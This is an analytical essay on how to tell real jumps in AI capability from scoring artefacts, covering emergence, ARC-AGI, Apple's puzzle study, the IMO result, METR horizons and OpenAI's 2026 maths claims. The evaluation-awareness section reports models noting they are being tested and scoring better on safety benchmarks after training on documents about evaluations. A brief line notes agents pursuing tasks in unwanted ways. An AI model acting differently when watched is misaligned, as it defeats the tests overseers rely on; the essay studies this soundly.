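| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps per problem | Problems solved | Length of problem it solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 1.0 | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | about 69 steps |

In this table, accuracy per step rises by only nine percentage points, while the share of problems solved rises by seventy. Errors fall from two per problem to one, and then to one for every five problems. Someone who saw only the share of problems solved might think the model had learned a new skill.

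Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of scoring explains many reports of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

share of answers entirely correct ≈ pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size, the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly too, but the share of correct answers can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. The researchers accept that this isn't true, but found that the resulting curves still resembled the published ones.

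"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models, but counting the wrong tokens in the same answers showed gradual improvement. A test with more problems also showed that the small models did better than chance. A model with 70% accuracy per step would solve a 20-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 such problems.

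Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit when the model's most probable option is correct. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. By choosing a suitable metric, they could also make image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

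Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the performance of model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. This was true for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that training runs with different random starting points can split into two distinct groups, so a single run may make a real jump even though the average over many runs rises gradually.

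A threshold can also matter in practice when the underlying curve is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets Schaeffer and colleagues' argument as a point about predictability, not an objection to all-or-nothing scoring. Someone who needs every step of a calculation to be right has good reason to score it that way. If a model solves 12% of such problems, that person has to redo most of them. At 82%, fewer than one in five needs redoing, and using the model may start to save time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, rather than testing it on problems of a fixed length.

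Two reasoning models can get the same benchmark score even though only one of them corrects its mistakes. A model that makes errors on 10% of steps and fixes half of those errors ends up with 95% of its steps right, the same as a model that makes errors on 5% of steps and never checks its work. Both solve about 36% of 20-step problems. No metric based on final answers can separate them, because the difference is in the steps before the answer.

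### Remarks about being tested

Reasoning models sometimes write in their traces that they may be taking a test. These remarks don't gain or lose points on a mathematics benchmark, so they can become much more common without affecting the scores.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which these remarks increased sharply after reinforcement learning meant to improve a model's capabilities. In a study it also describes, Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked the remarks through the training of OLMo-3. They were negligible during pretraining and became much more common after training on worked examples. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then suppressed them, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brought them back. Other researchers found that extending only the reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency.

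A model's remarks that it is being tested don't necessarily affect its benchmark score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such remarks into the traces of open-weight reasoning models and found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. When researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, the models did better on safety benchmarks even though they never wrote that they were being tested.

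The prompt seems to largely determine how likely a model is to make such a remark, since researchers can detect the tendency before the model writes any reasoning. A comparison between two checkpoints therefore has to use the same prompts, or a change in the questions could look like a change in the model.

### ARC Prize's reading of o3

Some tests are meant to let researchers infer something about how a model works from a high score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, wanted tasks that a model couldn't solve by recalling a procedure from its training. Scores rose slowly at first, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

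In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC Prize tasks, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase" and a qualitative shift in what AI could do. It suggested that earlier language models could only fetch and apply procedures they had already learned, whereas o3 searched through possible chains of thought to build a new procedure for each task. ARC Prize said it was speculating about the details because OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked.

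The article also gives reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize hadn't yet tested a version without that training. A high score also didn't require anything like o3's apparent method. Years earlier, programs that tried large numbers of candidate rules had scored up to 50%, and a combination of entries to ARC Prize's own competition that used little computing power could score 81%. The jump was still remarkable for a general-purpose language model, but it was stronger evidence of o3's abilities than of its method.

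The cheaper setting used six samples per task and the more expensive one used 1,024. Dividing total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings. The extra 12 points therefore came from more attempts at each task, not from longer thinking in each attempt. The additional attempts raised the cost per task from $26 to $4,560, while a person could do the same task for about $5.

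ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), and noted that it still failed some very easy tasks. It predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95%. It also described the original test as already "saturating". When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

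### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

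| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Perhaps the model spent much of its extra thinking in the Standard harness rediscovering what it had worked out on earlier moves. That theory doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it either.

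OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% with the official harness. According to The Decoder, that harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense old context. In one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. Sol's weights were the same in both cases, so neither the higher score nor the more capable play came from new training.

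Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra plays when it can use the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

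ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and this time it had more evidence about behaviour. Before launching the test, it had asked about 500 members of the public to play the games and recorded how many actions they took. It expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A model could finish some games by trying moves at random until something worked, but not in so few actions. Counting actions therefore rules out random guessing as an explanation, which counting finished games would not.

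Astra also wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. Entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a planned sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms and would mean little to anyone who hadn't followed the game. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but thought Astra's were more precise and denser. ARC Prize gives examples but no measurements, so it isn't clear whether this was a new behaviour or a more polished version of an old one. It also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

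### Apple's puzzles

A sudden collapse in a score can mislead in the same way as a sudden jump. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model.

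One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On the smallest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero, and the reasoning models began writing shorter traces, though they were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

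A single illegal move made a whole answer wrong, so the arithmetic of the 20-step problem applies here too. The chance of an answer with no errors, for two constant error rates, would be:

| Disks | Moves | 1% of moves wrong | 0.1% of moves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 1% of moves wrong, whatever the puzzle's size, solves most five-disk puzzles but hardly any eight-disk ones, with no change in how it reasons. If it caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, it would get the results in the last column. The collapse is therefore evidence that these models weren't correcting most of their errors, even though the rules make an illegal move easy to recognise.

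*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and told them to find each one by writing the number of the move in binary and looking for the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

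A constant error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results, though. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50. That fits an error rate of about 2% per move, but the same rate would cause failure in almost half of the five-disk puzzles, which Claude solved nearly every time. The error rate must have risen as the puzzles grew. *A model of errors in transformers* couldn't have detected this, because its puzzle always had ten disks.

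Apple's researchers also analysed the traces without relying on words like "wait". They used a program to extract each complete solution Claude proposed while thinking and check every move. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude tended to propose wrong solutions first and correct ones later, so continuing to search was useful. On easy ones, it often found a correct solution early and went on to consider wrong ones. In a puzzle with two disks, it found the three-move solution and then went through it again six times.

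Claude's checking could be unreliable as well as repetitive. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In one printed trace of the two-pair puzzle, Claude rejected three legal positions as violations, then missed a real violation and declared its answer perfect. A count of how often the model checks its work would include all of these faulty checks.

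### The objections and the retests

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected to the design of Apple's study. His clearest objection was that Apple had counted failures against the models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

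Lawsen also argued that models stopped writing out the Tower of Hanoi moves because the list was too long. One had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But by his own estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the moves for 12 disks, and the collapse came with far fewer. In tests he describes as preliminary, he asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models could produce the method, but such programs are common in textbooks, and writing one doesn't require keeping track of 32,767 moves.

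Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the method made no difference, and took this as evidence that the models are weak at following logical steps. But if the models make their errors while carrying out the steps, there is no reason to expect the method to help. The two sides largely agree that the models couldn't carry out long sequences of steps without a mistake, but disagree about whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

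In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the length limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of each answer wasn't the whole problem. But errors could still accumulate, because the model had to get every move right across all the requests. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

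When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing with only solvable puzzles, the result was very different. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four people, which takes nearly 200 crossings, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, without separating anyone from their agent. A boat for three is too small for this routine. A long solution can therefore be easier to find than a short one, so a graph of accuracy against the number of moves mixes the difficulty of carrying out many moves with the difficulty of working out what they are.

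*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a larger retest with nine kinds of puzzle and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy again fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles became more complex, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The results may not apply to the strongest models of autumn 2026, none of which were tested.

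Utsho and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy should decline gradually with difficulty if it is genuinely reasoning algorithmically, and that an abrupt collapse is a sign of shallow pattern-matching. Their discussion of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test, because they give the same formula for accumulating errors and say that this accumulation leads to a sharp collapse. The accuracy of a person who followed the right procedure but made occasional slips would also fall steeply.

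### Evidence for a qualitative change

Before anyone claims that an ability has emerged, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where they can, separate easy problems from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. These checks help to show whether a jump in a score is real. To show that a model has also started to work differently, researchers need to measure the behaviour itself. How large a change has to be before it counts as qualitative is partly a matter of judgement.

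| Evidence | How to get it | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour defined in advance | Decide what will count as checking or backtracking before reading the traces, and have people label a sample | Building a claim on a few memorable traces |
| Its rate before and after training | Use the same problems, prompts, length limit and harness both times | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model |
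| A comparison with the base model | Sample the base model many times, with more than one prompt | Calling an inherited habit new |
| An intervention | Add, block or remove the behaviour, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect on the answers | Crediting the behaviour with a gain that it only accompanied |
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Test the model on tasks unlike those in its training, at several levels of difficulty | Mistaking practice at one kind of problem for a general ability |

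## What evidence led developers to treat later models as a major change

Developers have usually announced a major change long before anyone had evidence this good. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at cyber-attacks. That August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra, and in September it gave Astra its highest cyber-risk rating.

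### Hours of work on proofs

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led the IMO project, says the first encouraging sign was progress on tasks like IMO problems, whose results are hard to verify. A program can mark an AIME answer by comparing it with a key, because the answer is a whole number. That method doesn't work for training on IMO problems, which ask for proofs. A proof may run to several pages, and two correct proofs can have almost nothing in common.

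Wei's core team included Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who had also worked on o1. Brown recalls a fair amount of scepticism inside the company. About two months before the competition, he offered to bet that the model would win a gold medal. A colleague who thought it had no chance would have taken the bet at two-to-one odds, but decided that betting against the team would be bad for morale.

Late in the project, the team let the model think for hours and tested it on a set of internal problems. Hsu says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that she began to think gold was within reach after Wei graded the results.

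The model worked on the 2025 IMO problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 human competitors did better. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to mark the proofs. Three of them marked each proof, and they agreed on every one. OpenAI also published the proofs as the model had written them, in a style that Wei calls "a little atrocious".

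Publicly available models had done far worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the evaluation site MathArena tested several of them on the same problems, choosing the best of 32 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13 points, six short of a bronze medal.

The team valued the method as much as the score. Brown and Wei had each spent years on single-purpose game-playing systems, and they now wanted techniques that would work outside mathematics. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the model had received very little training specific to the IMO. This is the company's own account, and nobody had independently confirmed the result when OpenAI announced it. Google DeepMind achieved the same score that year, which makes OpenAI's claim easier to believe but also suggests that other techniques could produce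 the same result.

The comparison with public models doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of more computation. Brown says that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours, and that the team also ran several agents in parallel. A test of the same model with a short time limit would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the extra time.

### Problem six

The model answered the sixth problem with "No answer". Hsu says the team had used a lot of computation on it and the result was a little disappointing, but she was glad the model hadn't made up a solution. Wei told Scientific American that the model's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge was one of the early signs of progress.

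Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier reasoning models gave convincing but wrong answers, and that finding the error could mean searching for a single reversed inequality. A Stanford professor had also been sending him the same hard problem after each model release. The earlier models gave wrong answers. The IMO model couldn't solve the problem either, but it responded that it couldn't.

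Rewards for correct answers don't encourage this restraint. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

reward for answering = p − c(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a refusal scores 0, answering beats refusing on average only when the model's chance of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty for wrong answers, as in the training of R1-Zero, a guess is never worse than a refusal. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should refuse when its chance of being right is below 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is below 75%. The IMO model may have been trained with such a penalty, or its graders may have penalised bluffing in another way. When Scientific American asked about the training, Wei described reinforcement learning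 only in general terms.

One refusal is weak evidence that a model can recognize problems it can't solve. To establish that, the team would need to report how often the model refused problems it could have solved and how often it made up answers to those it couldn't. Brown claims only that the model admits ignorance "at least more frequently".

Hsu couldn't follow the proofs, so he watched the tone of the traces instead. The model wrote "good" a lot when it seemed confident and used many question marks when it didn't, and he came to dread the phrase "Seems hard". Some evidence supports reading traces this way, since R1 changed its mind more often when probes of its hidden states showed less confidence. But researchers still have to check whether the confident proofs are right.

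The result changed research plans more than products. OpenAI didn't put the new techniques into GPT-5, and Wei said the company wouldn't release a model with this ability for several months. He told Sequoia Capital that an IMO problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, whereas a research result takes about 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, were "still very far away".

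### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview because the model can find and exploit flaws in software, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step cyber-attack, which the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts. This is another all-or-nothing score, so a modest improvement on each step could have produced it. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got 90% of them right would finish about 3% of the time, and one that got 96% right would finish about 27% of the time. With only ten attempts, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

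Even so, the threshold matters in practice, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. The result doesn't show where the ability came from, because a completed attack looks the same whether the ability came from training on cyber exercises or was a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning. If it was a by-product, developers should expect similar surprises in areas they aren't testing, whereas if it came from the exercises, they would know better where to look.

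Willison (2026) describes a less artificial example, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography. The company spent $100,000 on tokens and instructed the model not to settle for easy findings. The discoveries are evidence of the model's ability, but it had a large budget and encouragement from people.

### METR's measure of task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It isn't the time the model spends. METR gives models many tasks, records the successes and failures, and fits a curve to them. In a simplified form, the curve is

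P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the task's length for a person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks around and beyond that length. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, but researchers can't tell by how much.

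A small example shows how unstable the estimate then becomes. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, there are only ten of them, and the formula above gives the horizon:

| Successes on ten 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 24 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |

One lucky success can add days to the estimate. METR's actual calculation uses tasks of many lengths and also fits the steepness of the curve, but it has the same basic problem. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do longer tasks than most earlier models, but it doesn't reliably show how much longer, so it can't show whether the model was above the trend.

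### Ten results from GPT-6 Astra

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems. An internal version of Astra had produced the results, which included a tighter limit on how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions and a proof that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People then worked with Astra to prepare the manuscripts.

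Astra also translated the arguments into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A computer can check that each step follows from definitions and earlier results. Authors can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contained none. A complete Lean proof is much stronger verification than an exam score. An expert who confirms that the statement at the top expresses the intended result can be confident that the result is true without checking the rest of the proof.

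The first doubts concerned originality. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his and that OpenAI had not properly credited it. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said he was stunned by the group-theory result until he read it as he would a human paper. He and his colleagues found that its main step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later revised the wording.

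Miller's complaint about credit is serious whatever the proof shows about the model's ability. The ingredients for the group-theory result had been in print for seven years, but the people who knew them hadn't found the theorem. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". The model combined old ideas in a new way, as in the experiments on composing skills, but here the problem mattered to mathematicians.

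It is harder to judge how large an advance Astra was over earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how far ahead Astra was of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for its earlier models on the same problems.

Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to have Astra attempt. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, an outside expert made the same objection, and added that the reported cost left out people's time and earlier unsuccessful attempts. Ten successes out of twelve problems would mean that Astra could solve most open problems of that kind, while ten out of a thousand would mean that it solved one in a hundred. The proofs would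 be equally valid in either case, but the success rate would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to use the model.

### The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger model

Most of OpenAI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 didn't come from Astra, though news reports often treat them as one achievement. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution by an unreleased model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Astra only translated the proof into Lean.

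The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four statements in the official description of the prize problem, any one of which would count as a solution.

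OpenAI says a "step change" in the new model's performance helped persuade its researchers to try all the open Millennium Prize Problems. They had also heard a rumour that two of the problems had been solved. They divided agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of each question, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved. They used another program to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached the solution after 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

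If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours on the problem. That is close to the hundreds of thousands of human hours Wei had expected such problems to need, though an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's. The result came from a system of agents steered by people, so it is weaker evidence of what one model can do with one long trace.

The rumour turned out to concern two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. The company thinks it unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

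The next set of results came closer to testing what the model could do without a large team of agents. On 6 October, OpenAI published many more results from the unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Outsiders can't test that claim until they can use the model.

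| | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal version of Astra | Stronger unreleased model | Same unreleased model |
| Results | Ten problems | Navier–Stokes and a related problem | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups |
| Computation | Tokens worth about $2,000 | Millions of dollars | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| Lean proofs | All ten | Yes | Many, but not all |
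| Problems tried | Not given in the announcement | All open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | About 4,000 |

The last figure, from The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, partly answers the complaint about failures. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of those it tried. That rate would disappoint someone who needed one particular problem solved, but it would still produce a great deal of new mathematics in a field with thousands of open problems.

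### What the Lean proofs verify

Lean proofs can take a lot of work to write. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had translated into Lean. So it is not surprising that some of the October manuscripts came without Lean versions, but readers have to check those manuscripts by other means.

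A Lean proof also verifies only what is written in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's code with the paper it accompanied and reports that the code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the matching results in the paper do. The researchers focus on one result, Lemma 8.6, and conclude that the Lean code can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. When they asked a version of Astra about the lemma, it gave the same assessment.

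Hansen doesn't think this invalidates the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), he believes the code does contain a solution, just not the one in the paper, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. The main claim looks fairly secure, but mathematicians who want to understand why it is true have less to work from, because the proof they can read is not the one a computer has checked.

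On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that the model had also proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. It published the model's arguments for both. It also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has given this 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until other experts can read the proof, it should carry little weight as evidence of a further advance.

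### Astra and the Critical level

Astra also crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities have a High level and, above it, a Critical level. In February 2026, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as Critical. It then gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities and released a public version that refuses advanced requests.

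In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Astra did so well on several cybersecurity tests that the tests could hardly measure further improvement. OpenAI also had the model attack the company's own systems, where it found real vulnerabilities and helped fix them. The company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. This is better evidence of what OpenAI believed than its launch material, because companies don't usually reassign that many engineers for publicity.

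A model can reach a higher safety level without improving suddenly. A company that divides a continuous scale into levels will eventually have to announce that a model has reached the next one, even if each model is only slightly better than the last. Developers can also make that announcement early when they are uncertain, because they may reasonably restrict a model that they can't show to be safe. OpenAI has also paused some of its work because long-running agents kept pursuing their tasks in ways it didn't want.

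Brockman gives other reasons for calling Astra "qualitatively more capable". He says it had "crossed the threshold" in operating a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, which had been an OpenAI goal since 2015. He also says that some of the instructions OpenAI painstakingly wrote to help earlier models now make Astra perform worse. This is an unusually direct sign of changed behaviour, because it suggests that Astra does the tasks differently. Running Astra and an earlier model with and without the instructions would be an easy test, but Brockman gives no figures.

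### The case for continuity

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with Astra. This rate of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had found for the preceding period. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos Preview was also close to the existing trend. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

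These observations are evidence against any one model in 2025 or 2026 being a sharp break from the one before, but they are a weaker objection to the original claims about o1. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best scores had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A later model that stays on this trend continues the faster progress that began around the time reasoning models arrived. However, OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024, and other improvements may have contributed to the speedup.

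A particular ability can also become useful while an index stays on trend. In the simplified formula for METR's measure, a model with a two-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 20% of the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes it half the time, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes it 80% of the time. The ability can therefore become dependable even if the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Brockman similarly says that progress looks like an exponential from far away and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. He says most people's threshold for artificial general intelligence will fall somewhere around Astra, but it could be the model before or the one after.

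The pace of research can rise much less than the speed of coding. If writing code takes a third of a research team's time and a model makes that part ten times faster, the whole project takes 70% as long as before, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. Coding would have changed completely, but research would not be twice as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them.

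The two sides are therefore often measuring different things, and both can be right about the same model. Developers point to a task that a model can now finish, or to a risk that now requires a decision, while those who argue for continuity cite averages over many tasks or the output of a whole organisation.

They still disagree about prediction. If progress was ordinary, forecasters should have been able to predict roughly when models would reach each milestone. Wei's ladder allows a crude test. Going from problems that take an hour and a half to research that takes 1,500 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At METR's fastest published rate of one doubling every 89 days, that would take almost two and a half years. OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes, a harder problem by Wei's reckoning, after fourteen months. This is weak evidence against continuity, because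 a trend in typical performance is of little use for predicting when the first spectacular success will come. METR's horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, while OpenAI had thousands of agents work on several famous problems and needed to solve only one.

### How this evidence compares with o1's

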